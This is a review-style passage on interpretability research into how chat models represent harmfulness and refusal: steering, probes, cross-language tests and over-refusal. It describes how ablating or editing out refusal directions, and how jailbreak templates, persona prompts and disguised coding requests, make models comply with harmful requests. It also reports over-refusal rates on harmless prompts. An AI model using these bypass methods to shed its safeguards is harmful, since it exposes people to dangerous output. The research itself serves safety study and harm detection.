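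Different refusal directions seem to act through the same connections later in the model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to obtain refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The directions had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. The researchers then traced which connections between model components carried the effect of steering. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect, and those identified for one direction worked nearly as well for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. However, these experiments traced the effects of steering, and ordinary refusals may use somewhat different connections.

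The number of working directions is thus a poor guide to the number of mechanisms. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why with a simple approximation. Adding a small vector $v$ changes the model's output by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive the output is to each part of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

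$$J(v + v_0) = Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect although they point in different directions. Their experiments involved traits such as politeness, but the argument applies equally to refusal.

It is unclear where the routes merge. Khindkar and Povarova repeated their ablations at three layers and concluded that harmful prompts and questions about the model's instructions use separate circuits, because the effects appeared at different depths. At the latest of these layers, however, ablating the harm-related features also weakened refusals to answer questions about the instructions, as one would expect if the routes had merged by then. About 20 test prompts per category are too few to establish whether the circuits are separate or have merged by that layer.

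A shared signal does not fully explain refusal. Some of Gemma's non-safety refusals persisted after ablating the safety direction, and Wollschläger and colleagues found directions that barely affect one another. Text the model has already written can also sustain a refusal. In a model that reasons in writing before it answers, *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering at the template tokens reversed up to 39% of refusals when the original reasoning stayed in place and 70% when it was removed.

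If several mechanisms can activate the same refusal direction, a high value on that direction indicates that the model is likely to refuse, but not what in the prompt caused it. Harm cannot be the only trigger, since models also refuse harmless questions, such as those about a missing attachment or their own instructions. Alarming words could activate the direction through a separate mechanism from harm. Refusal would then depend on harm for some prompts and on surface form for others, even within one model.

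Over-refusal offers some support for this idea. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks involving alarming text, such as translating a sentence about making a toxic gas. The average activation difference between refused and answered tasks had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, and this difference varied with the task. A probe could distinguish over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests as early as the first layer, but the researchers caution that the probe may have relied on differences in wording between the datasets.

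A comparison in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* has the same problem. The model refused on safety grounds to answer a question about erasing evidence from a crime scene, but asked for clarification when given a vaguer version that never mentioned a crime. The rewrite removed both the alarming words and the information that made the request harmful. The study's internal measurements are also limited because they were taken just before the reply begins, when the activations may already reflect the refusal the model is about to write. Finding out what the model detected in the prompt requires looking at earlier token positions.

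## Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last template token, just before the reply. They had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens are missing. Since the request itself is unchanged, part of what produces a refusal must happen at the template tokens, after the model has processed the request.

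### Sorting the model's mistakes

A model usually refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so a difference between its activations on the two could reflect either harm or refusal. To separate these, Zhao and colleagues examined cases where the model answered a harmful prompt or refused a harmless one. They sorted plainly worded requests to chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 into four groups, by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it.

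The two groups that the model handled correctly served as reference points. Let $\mu_R$ be the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused, and $\mu_A$ the average on harmless prompts that it answered. The score

$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_R) - \cos(x, \mu_A)$$

is positive if an activation $x$ lies closer to the refused harmful prompts and negative if it lies closer to the answered harmless ones. The mistakes fell on different sides at the two positions:

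| Prompt | Closer group at the last instruction token | Closer group at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

Prompts grouped by harm at the last instruction token and by how the model responded at the last template token. A post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports results for the other template tokens and for the two tokens just before the end of the instruction. The last instruction token was the only position where both kinds of mistake fell on the correct side in all three models.

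The post also raises an objection to the template-token result. By the end of the template, the model might have misclassified the harmless prompts as harmful and the harmful ones as harmless. Its activations would then still represent harm, though incorrectly, and would group in the same way, so distinguishing between the two readings requires an intervention.

### Two directions that both cause refusal

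Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts at the last instruction token. They took the refusal direction from the last template token. Adding either direction to harmless prompts made all three models refuse. But the two directions are almost perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, according to the slides for their conference talk.

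The researchers then designed a task in which the effects should differ if the directions represent different things. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. They call this the reply inversion task, because a harmful request now calls for an affirmative word, where it would normally lead to a refusal. The slides give one example of each kind:

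| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is weak evidence by itself because a direction with no effect would have done the same. The bomb request is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", the correct answer for a harmless request. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

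But models also use the word "No" to refuse. One reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction seems to elicit words that express refusal. Without the forced choice, they would expect the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer with something like "No". The direction may therefore be more closely tied to the words models usually use to decline than to a decision to decline.

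This objection doesn't apply to the harmfulness direction, which produces refusals in ordinary conversation and "Certainly" in the inversion task. In both settings, the later layers respond as they would to a harmful request, and the effect isn't tied to particular words. But like the refusal direction, the harmfulness direction is a difference in means, so it may reflect alarming wording as well as harm.

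### How much a low cosine similarity proves

A cosine similarity of 0.1 sounds like strong evidence of two separate concepts, but two directions can share a component and still be nearly perpendicular. Suppose that both differences in means contain the same harm component $h$, and that each also contains something specific to its position:

$$d_{\text{inst}} = h + f, \qquad d_{\text{post}} = h + g.$$

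At the end of the instruction, $f$ might reflect how the prompts tend to end. At the end of the template, $g$ might reflect preparation for the first word of the reply. If the three parts are perpendicular, and $f$ and $g$ are each three times as long as $h$, then

$$\cos(d_{\text{inst}}, d_{\text{post}}) = \frac{1}{1 + 9} = 0.1,$$

even though the harm component is identical in both.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted harm directions from four small chat models in two ways. One used activations at the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did, and the other used the highest value of each residual stream coordinate across the prompt. At the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3), yet each still detected harm in activations collected the other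 way. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was at least 0.91 in every case.

Llorente-Saguer concludes that such a procedure finds a direction suited to one way of reading the activations, which may not be the feature the model uses. The angle between the two directions is therefore little evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. The main evidence comes from the model's mistakes and from the inversion task, where the directions had different effects.

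### What remains when refusal is gone

If harm and refusal are separate signals, it should be possible to remove one and keep the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that the harm signal remained largely unchanged. Llorente-Saguer got a similar result with public chat models that other people had edited to remove the refusal direction from the weights. Harm was as easy to detect in these models as in the originals, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other.

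Llorente-Saguer could detect harm almost as well in the base models, which had no chat training. Most of the distinction must therefore come from pretraining, as Arditi and colleagues' experiment on base models suggested. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports that directions from late in pretraining can already steer the finished chat model, though only modestly, while directions from any later stage steer it much more effectively. Pretraining seems to teach the model to distinguish harmful from harmless text, and later training seems to strengthen that distinction's effect on the reply.

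To test whether the harmfulness signal is useful in practice, Zhao and colleagues built Latent Guard, a classifier that labels a prompt as harmful or harmless by which group its activation is closer to. They tested it on harmful requests that had got past the models' refusals through persuasive framing. Using Qwen2's activations, it correctly classified 75% of these requests, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. So Qwen2 usually complied with these requests even though its activations marked them as harmful. However, the signal is not very precise. When Llorente-Saguer set Latent Guard's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 58% of the harmful ones.

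The harm signal also depends on the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) uses a separate linear probe for each of 55 harmful subjects, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. These categories still have a good deal in common. The 55 directions lie mostly within a space of few dimensions, and steering along the dominant dimension nearly eliminated harmful output.

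The remaining differences between categories may reflect topic rather than harm. A direction computed from weapons requests and ordinary requests contains the topic of weapons as well as the danger, and a direction for scams contains money and jobs. If so, the refusal directions would vary less because a refusal is much the same whatever the topic.

### Where the signals separate

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, traced the two directions through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They computed both from the same 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless prompts from UltraChat, changing only the token position. The directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32, where they were almost identical. By layer 27 they were nearly perpendicular. The researchers found a similar structure in five model families.

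The middle layers matter because researchers usually find the direction that controls refusal there. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues to the same model and selected a direction at about layer 12. At that depth, the direction that best controls refusal is also close to the harmfulness direction. This would make sense if the model first represents harm and later layers turn that into a refusal. Because the two directions are close, a refusal direction taken from a middle layer may represent harm to a considerable degree, so the conclusion that refusal directions carry only a shallow refusal signal may not hold at every depth.

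Chua and colleagues also measured both directions at layer 27 on prompts that had elicited harmful replies. Prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona produced a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal. Requests that another model had reworded produced a weak harm signal but a strong refusal signal. Requests disguised as programming tasks lowered both signals and looked much like harmless prompts. A model can thus comply with a harmful request because it fails to detect the harm, or despite detecting it.

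This account does not easily explain the reworded requests, because the model complied with them despite a strong refusal signal. Either a strong signal at layer 27 is not enough to cause a refusal, or the direction was responding to something else in these prompts. Both are possible, since AdvBench and UltraChat differ in many ways besides harm.

The researchers then averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They subtracted the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones to get a harmfulness direction. To get a refusal direction, they compared refusals with the harmful replies the model gave to the same prompts when they ablated the original refusal direction. At layer 27, each new direction resembled its counterpart from the prompt, and the harmfulness and refusal directions were again nearly perpendicular.

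With the persona prompts and the reworded requests, both signals became strong while the model was writing its harmful reply. With the disguised requests they rose less, but still above the level for harmless replies. The model's activations could therefore reflect harm in the reply even when they had not reflected it in the prompt. Chua and colleagues think this signal came too late to change the model's course, because it had already begun to comply. Harm in a prompt also does not automatically produce a harm signal, since the disguised requests changed only the surface form of what was asked and produced almost no signal.

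Finally, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that harmful prompts activated both the harm and refusal directions and harmless prompts activated neither. Refusals of XSTest's safe prompts fell from 10.9% to 3.5%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised them to 23.9%. One explanation is that the harm signal separates dangerous requests from those that merely sound dangerous more accurately than the model's refusals do, so linking refusal to that signal corrects some mistakes. But the new training also penalised both signals on harmless prompts and kept the model's replies to those prompts close to the original ones, and either measure could have reduced over-refusal on its own.

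### Refusal directions in other languages

Translation changes nearly every word of a request, and often its grammar and script, but keeps its meaning. If the refusal direction responded mainly to particular English words, it should not work in other languages.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a refusal direction from one language works in others by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. Ablating the English refusal direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in every language and model they tried. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, raising compliance to around 90% or more in most languages. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for different languages were roughly parallel at the layer they were extracted from.

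The models refused more often in some languages than in others. Before any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured this with a silhouette score, which is higher when two groups are compact and far apart. English scored 0.50 in this model, but the other scores do not fit the explanation well. German scored lower than Yoruba (0.22 compared with 0.32), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

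Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with three languages for which there is less training data. The model complied with 25% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English. When a model already complies so often, ablation has little room to make a difference, so Ivanova measured how much of the remaining room it used:

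$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}},$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. A value of 1 means that ablation removed all remaining refusals, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian direction worked nearly as well except in Bashkir. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English ($\Delta = 0.01$), and ablating it in Bashkir made the model refuse more often. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages in which the model rarely refuses do not reliably control refusal in any language. This conclusion may be slightly too strong, because ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72% ($\Delta = 0.63$).

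One possible explanation for these failures is that, in a language where the model answers most harmful requests, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts can contain harm but little refusal. A direction taken from that difference would then fail to control refusal, as expected if the signals are separate. However, harmful and harmless prompts were also poorly separated in Bashkir and Tajik, so the harm signal may have been weak as well. Machine translation may have contributed. Ivanova checked the Bashkir prompts using knowledge of Russian and Turkish, and had the least confidence in them.

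### A shared harm signal and a late refusal

The refusal directions in these experiments came from harmful and harmless prompts, so they may contain signals of both harmfulness and refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) computed a separate direction for each. They tested English and five Indian languages on Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer Indian model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The harm direction was the average difference between 100 harmful prompts and 100 closely matched harmless ones. The refusal direction was the average difference between replies in which the model refused and replies in which it complied.

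At layer 11, the harm directions were very similar across languages. Their cosine similarities were about 0.95 between any two Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. This is also where the model's activations carried the least information about language. A probe could identify the language of a prompt 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. (Guessing would give 17%.)

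The refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. The length of the difference between refusing and complying grew from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18, though some of that growth may only reflect the larger activations at the end of the network.

Steering showed that the two directions are nevertheless connected. The researchers took harmful requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction at layer 10 while it generated each token. The model now refused 65% of them, and only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same length turned about 13% of the harmful requests into refusals. Adding the harm direction during a single pass through the network had no lasting effect, because the extra push toward refusal faded before it reached the output. In this model, the harm signal seems to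 act on the reply gradually, over many tokens. (The same may not be true of models that answer without reasoning first, which the researchers did not test in this way.)

The effect of steering also depended on the layer. In a separate test, steering at layer 8 produced refusals for 93% of the harmful requests, but steering at layer 14 did so for only 29%, apparently because the response was already determined by then in most cases. Adding the refusal direction did not reliably cause refusals. The direction distinguished refusals from other replies, but it mostly reflected earlier processing.

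The differences between languages may stem from Sarvam-30B's mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, or experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use was most strongly correlated with harm. English shared five to seven of them with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at layer 18. The model may therefore represent harm similarly in every language but turn it into a refusal by different routes, some of which work better than others.

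Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found much less agreement between languages. They trained probes for harm in 18 languages on three other models and compared the probes' directions. Even for the languages with the most training data, the directions were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one, whereas a cosine similarity of 0.90 corresponds to only 26 degrees. For the languages with the least data, such as Yoruba and Guaraní, the angle was close to 90 degrees.

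The methods may account for much of this gap. Ifebi and colleagues used trained classifiers, whose directions can differ from the difference between the two groups' means, and measured activations at the last template token. Kompella and Mahajan used differences in mean activations taken from the prompt itself. The studies also used different models and mostly different languages, so it remains unclear how similar harm signals are across languages. In both studies, though, models sometimes complied with harmful requests in languages where harm was easy to detect in their activations. Ifebi and colleagues found this in languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Hindi and Turkish. In Yoruba and Zulu, their probes were barely better than chance in the late layers, so the harm signal itself seems to be missing in those languages.

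### What translation leaves in place

The results across languages make it unlikely that refusal depends only on a list of English words. But translation can preserve a request's tone and style as well as its harm. A sinister phrase usually remains sinister in German or Thai, and Wang and colleagues took their prompts from AdvBench, Alpaca and similar collections, whose stylistic differences would mostly carry over.

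Llorente-Saguer found that final punctuation alone could separate the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts almost perfectly. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended with any punctuation mark, and a classifier using only final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer therefore deleted the final punctuation before measuring anything. The problem is especially serious for the harmfulness direction, because researchers read it at the last token of the instruction, which in unedited AdvBench prompts is the full stop or contains it.

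Matched prompts remove most such cues. Ifebi and colleagues made a harmless version of each of 385 AdvBench prompts by replacing only the harmful phrases, and reviewers checked that sentence structure and length stayed the same. Their probes still distinguished the two versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.85 in all but the languages with the least training data. The harm signal therefore can't depend only on punctuation, length or sentence structure. But it could still depend on vocabulary, as with the templates of Neuwinger and colleagues. In one pair, a letter "inciting violence or harm" becomes one "encouraging peace and support", and a probe could tell these apart by the word "violence" alone.

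## Whether the internal harm signal reads harm or wording

Wording could account for much of the harm signal, including the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues reported. *False Sense of Security* makes the strongest case for this view, arguing that probes for harmful prompts mostly learn how such prompts are usually worded.

### The case that probes learn wording

*False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt, in chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts.

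The probes' accuracy fell sharply on new datasets. The researchers trained probes to separate Alpaca from one of two harmful collections, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on two other harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. No probe recognised more than 44% of the AdvBench prompts or 31% of the HarmBench prompts, and one probe on Llama 3.1 70B recognised only 0.4% of AdvBench. Random guessing would have caught half, so this probe must have learned something that placed almost all of AdvBench on the harmless side. Grammar is a plausible explanation, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench and Alpaca mostly contain commands. A probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would do very well in training and then classify AdvBench as harmless.

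A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences, without access to the model, did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets. Its accuracy was 84–100%, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, reached 94–98%. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects harm.

The researchers then had GPT-4o sanitise the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In a further step, GPT-4o rephrased the sanitised prompts. The correct label for both new versions is "benign", so accuracy on them is the share that the probe calls benign. These are the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

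| Model | Original prompts | Sanitised | Sanitised and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Gemma probe still classified about three quarters of the sanitised prompts as malicious. Rephrasing these prompts did not make them any less harmful, but the probe then classified most of them as benign, so it must have been responding largely to phrasing. Vocabulary mattered too, since probes flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which share vocabulary with unsafe ones.

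The sanitised prompts were not always natural English. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and the instructions gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money". Some prompts may have been odd enough to affect the model, and rephrasing may have removed that oddness along with the original phrasing. But this seems unlikely to explain a change as large as Qwen2.5's, from 26.4% to 99.8%.

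### Whether register drowns out harm

A more radical argument concerns register, meaning the difference between a command ("Write a tutorial on how to make a candle") and a statement ("Candles are wax objects"). An experiment posted online in 2026 varied register and harm separately in 20 sets of four prompts. Each set had a harmful and a harmless command with nearly the same words, and a harmful and a harmless statement on the same subjects. The experimenter measured how far each prompt's activation extended along one direction in nine models with up to 8 billion parameters.

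The results use partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{error}}}.$$

Here $SS$ is a sum of squared deviations, and a value near 1 means that the factor explains nearly all the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for harm. In 77% of the sets, the harmless version scored higher than the harmful one.

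This direction came from pairs of opening phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", unlike the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which came from harmful and harmless prompts. A direction that separates two styles of reply could easily respond to the style of a prompt, and its behaviour reveals little about directions obtained in other ways.

In a stronger follow-up test, the experimenter computed a new direction from the differences between harmful and harmless commands. This should have excluded register, because both members of each pair were commands. Register still had a much larger effect than harm, with a partial eta squared of 0.613 compared with 0.006.

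The design favours register, though. The experiment averaged activations over all the tokens of a prompt. A command and a statement differ in almost every word, but the harmful and harmless versions differ in only one or a few, so averaging dilutes the effect of harm much more. A direction slightly misaligned with harm could also respond more to register than to harm. If moving from command to statement shifts an activation 20 times as far as moving from harmless to harmful, a direction with components of 0.99 along harm and 0.10 along register responds twice as strongly to register. Changing a command to a statement also changes the harm, because a statement describing what bombs are is not a request.

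The experiment does show that matched pairs do not guarantee a direction free of register. It does not show that harm is absent from the activations, because another direction might read it well. (Probing for harm across several grammatical forms is a more direct test.)

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence about the model

*False Sense of Security* supports its claim about probes well, but it is less convincing when it claims that the model's internal representations also mainly reflect the structure of a prompt. If harm and phrasing always occur together in a probe's training data, the probe can learn phrasing even when the model represents harm perfectly.

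Suppose that activations have one coordinate for harm, $h$, and one for phrasing, $p$, and that differences in phrasing are three times as large. Ordinary harmless prompts are at (0, 0) and harmful prompts with typical AdvBench phrasing at (1, 3). If a probe sees only these two kinds of prompt, the boundary that separates them by the widest margin lies halfway between them. The score is

$$s = 1 \cdot (h - 0.5) + 3 \cdot (p - 1.5),$$

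and the probe calls a prompt malicious when $s$ is positive. It makes both kinds of error on prompts it has not seen:

| Prompt | Harm, phrasing | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised, same phrasing | (0, 3) | +4 | Malicious |
| Sanitised and rephrased | (0, 0) | −5 | Benign |
| Harmful, unfamiliar phrasing | (1, 0) | −4 | Benign |

The real experiments show the same pattern, including the failure on new datasets. Yet the first coordinate separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. A probe trained on all four combinations of harm and phrasing would put its boundary at $h = 0.5$, give phrasing no weight and label every prompt correctly.

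The results of Ifebi and colleagues suggest that real activations resemble this example. They trained their probes on both versions of each matched AdvBench prompt, and the probes could distinguish them. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were not trained on any harmless prompts with AdvBench phrasing. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, trained a harm detector on the activations of Falcon-Mamba 7B. They tested it on harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, which are stock texts that people put around a request to get past refusals. The detector initially flagged 78% of these harmless requests. After they added harmless requests in templates to its training data, it flagged none. The model itself did not change, so its activations must already have carried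 the distinction between harmful requests and harmless ones in templates.

Better training data does not always help. In Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with the kind of layer used in Falcon-Mamba, a detector at one site still flagged every wrapped harmless request after the same change. That site may not distinguish harmful from harmless wrapped requests, or it may do so in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

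*False Sense of Security* also tested whether the models could identify harmful prompts when asked directly. They labelled at least 96.5% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones. It concludes that the models understand harm and that the probes fail to use this understanding. But these were the original prompts, whose wording indicates whether they are harmful, so a model could have relied on the same cues as the probes. Asking about the sanitised prompts would have been a better test.

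How well a probe works also depends on what the model is doing when the researcher reads its activations. David and Fomin (*Prompted to Discriminate*, 2026) appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and trained a probe at the end of that instruction. On datasets the probe had not seen, this raised the average AUROC by 3 to 4 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B, but by less than 1 point in Qwen3.5 9B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain did not depend on naming harm. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe detects harm itself. But if an added instruction can make a signal easier to read, a probe's failure without one is weak evidence that the signal is absent.

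### Training on more varied prompts

If narrow training data causes the collapse, probes trained on many sources should generalise better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points, which is substantial but far from a collapse.

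*False Sense of Security*, however, reports accuracy at a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. A probe can rank prompts well and still have low accuracy if all its scores shift on a new dataset.

Fomin also looked at which sparse autoencoder features such a classifier relied on. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ after training on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. The retention of the feature is

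$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, while a value near zero or below means that its usefulness depends on one dataset. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts tied to the make-up of the training data. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. A feature for alarming words would also keep its weight if those words were common in every harmful dataset, so high retention does not prove that a feature represents harm.

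Some probes transfer without much loss. *Before the Last Token* (2026) reports that probes developed on SorryBench, another collection of harmful requests, detected 99.2–99.8% of AdvBench prompts and 96.2–100% of HarmBench prompts in three models. The near-total failures in *False Sense of Security* therefore do not apply to all probes. But both test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a probe that flags too many prompts would also score well, and these probes did raise false alarms on XSTest.

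### Prompts that share their alarming words

XSTest is a harder test because alarming words appear in both its safe and its unsafe prompts. Kwon trained a harm probe on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts in Qwen2.5 1.5B and applied it to XSTest, then repeated the test after adding a second harmful collection, MaliciousInstruct, to the training data:

| Harmful training data | Average score, unsafe prompts | Average score, safe prompts | Safe prompts flagged | AUROC |
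|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.49 | 0.21 | 12% | 0.79 |
| AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct | 0.89 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.78 |

Adding the second collection left the AUROC almost unchanged but raised the scores of both safe and unsafe prompts, so many more safe prompts crossed the threshold. A probe's false-alarm rate can therefore change greatly even when it separates safe from unsafe prompts equally well. This may partly explain why *False Sense of Security* found false-alarm rates of 40–80% on XSTest, while Kwon's first probe had a rate of only 12%.

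Kwon concludes that the probe detects harm rather than alarming vocabulary, but is calibrated to AdvBench's phrasing. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench prompts and only 0.49 on unsafe XSTest prompts. AdvBench requests may be somewhat more harmful on average, but phrasing probably accounts for much of the gap.

Kwon also found that the probe gave AdvBench prompts nearly the same average score whether they contained alarming words (0.983) or not (0.982). This is weaker evidence that the probe detects harm than it seems, because a probe that had learned AdvBench's phrasing, which both groups share, would be expected to give the same result.

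Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself, so alarming words appeared in both classes during training as well. The study used four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Tsatsos held out one type of safe prompt at a time, along with its unsafe counterparts. For example, a probe that had to distinguish killing a Python process from killing a person had not trained on any prompts of that type.

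The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93. The best text-only classifier, which counted short character sequences, reached 0.73. Counting whole words gave 0.68, and prompt length gave 0.51, which is no better than chance. The activations therefore contained much relevant information that these simple counts missed.

Much of this advantage disappeared on OR-Bench, a separate set of 1,319 alarming but harmless prompts and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier, and the probe on Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than the classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts and 29–42% of the alarming harmless ones, but at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, which come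 from the benchmark's own moderation.

A probe could outperform a word-count classifier by relying on the meanings of single words, so a higher score does not show that it captures the meaning of a whole request. The classifier was trained on only 450 prompts and had no information about words outside them, while a language model's activations carry word meanings learned from an enormous amount of text. A probe that learns to associate "stab" with danger could extend this to "poison" because the model represents the two words similarly. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the meanings of individual words, from a model trained on a large body of text, but no information about how they combine.

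### What a decisive probe experiment would hold fixed

A test that separates harm from wording needs harmful and harmless prompts that come from the same source and match in sentence structure, length and punctuation. The two sets should also use the same words equally often, so that the harm depends on how the words are combined. "How can I tell if my neighbour has moved money out of my account?" and "How can I move money out of my neighbour's account?" share most of their words, but only the second is a request for help with theft.

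The training prompts need the same balance as the test prompts, or the probe may learn wording, as in the invented example. The test prompts should use new templates and new kinds of harm, and both prompts in a pair should be in the same set, training or test. A text classifier with access to word meanings should score no better than chance.

Bosco and Srinivasan meet some of these conditions in their test of Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which carries information from one token to the next in a running state instead of using attention. They wrote sentence templates by hand and filled them with pairs of actions, one harmful and one harmless, of equal length. A probe that used only surface features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance.

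Harm probes did much better, though the result depended on which part of the layer they read. For each token, the layer computes three quantities that control what it writes into the running state and what it reads out. Probes on the step size, which sets how much each token writes into the state, reached an AUROC of 0.95, while probes on the other two reached 0.79 and 0.78. Probes on the output that the layer adds to the residual stream did best, at 0.99.

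These results rule out length and sentence structure as explanations, and the score of 0.54 suggests that simple word cues were not enough either. But vocabulary could still explain the result, because the harmful and harmless actions use different words. A probe could score highly by detecting the meanings of individual dangerous verbs and nouns without combining them, and a surface probe with no access to word meanings would not reveal this.

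A second experiment held out one category of XSTest prompts at a time. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.95 across categories but was only 0.78 for discrimination. Some of XSTest's safe prompts in that category combine a real group with a nonsensical form of discrimination, and others combine a made-up group with a real form. Single words therefore help less than usual, because whether such a prompt is harmful depends on both the group and the act. The low score is consistent with a probe that relies partly on single words, though one category is limited evidence. Bosco and Srinivasan also warn that scores on their matched pairs can depend on which pairs are in the training set.

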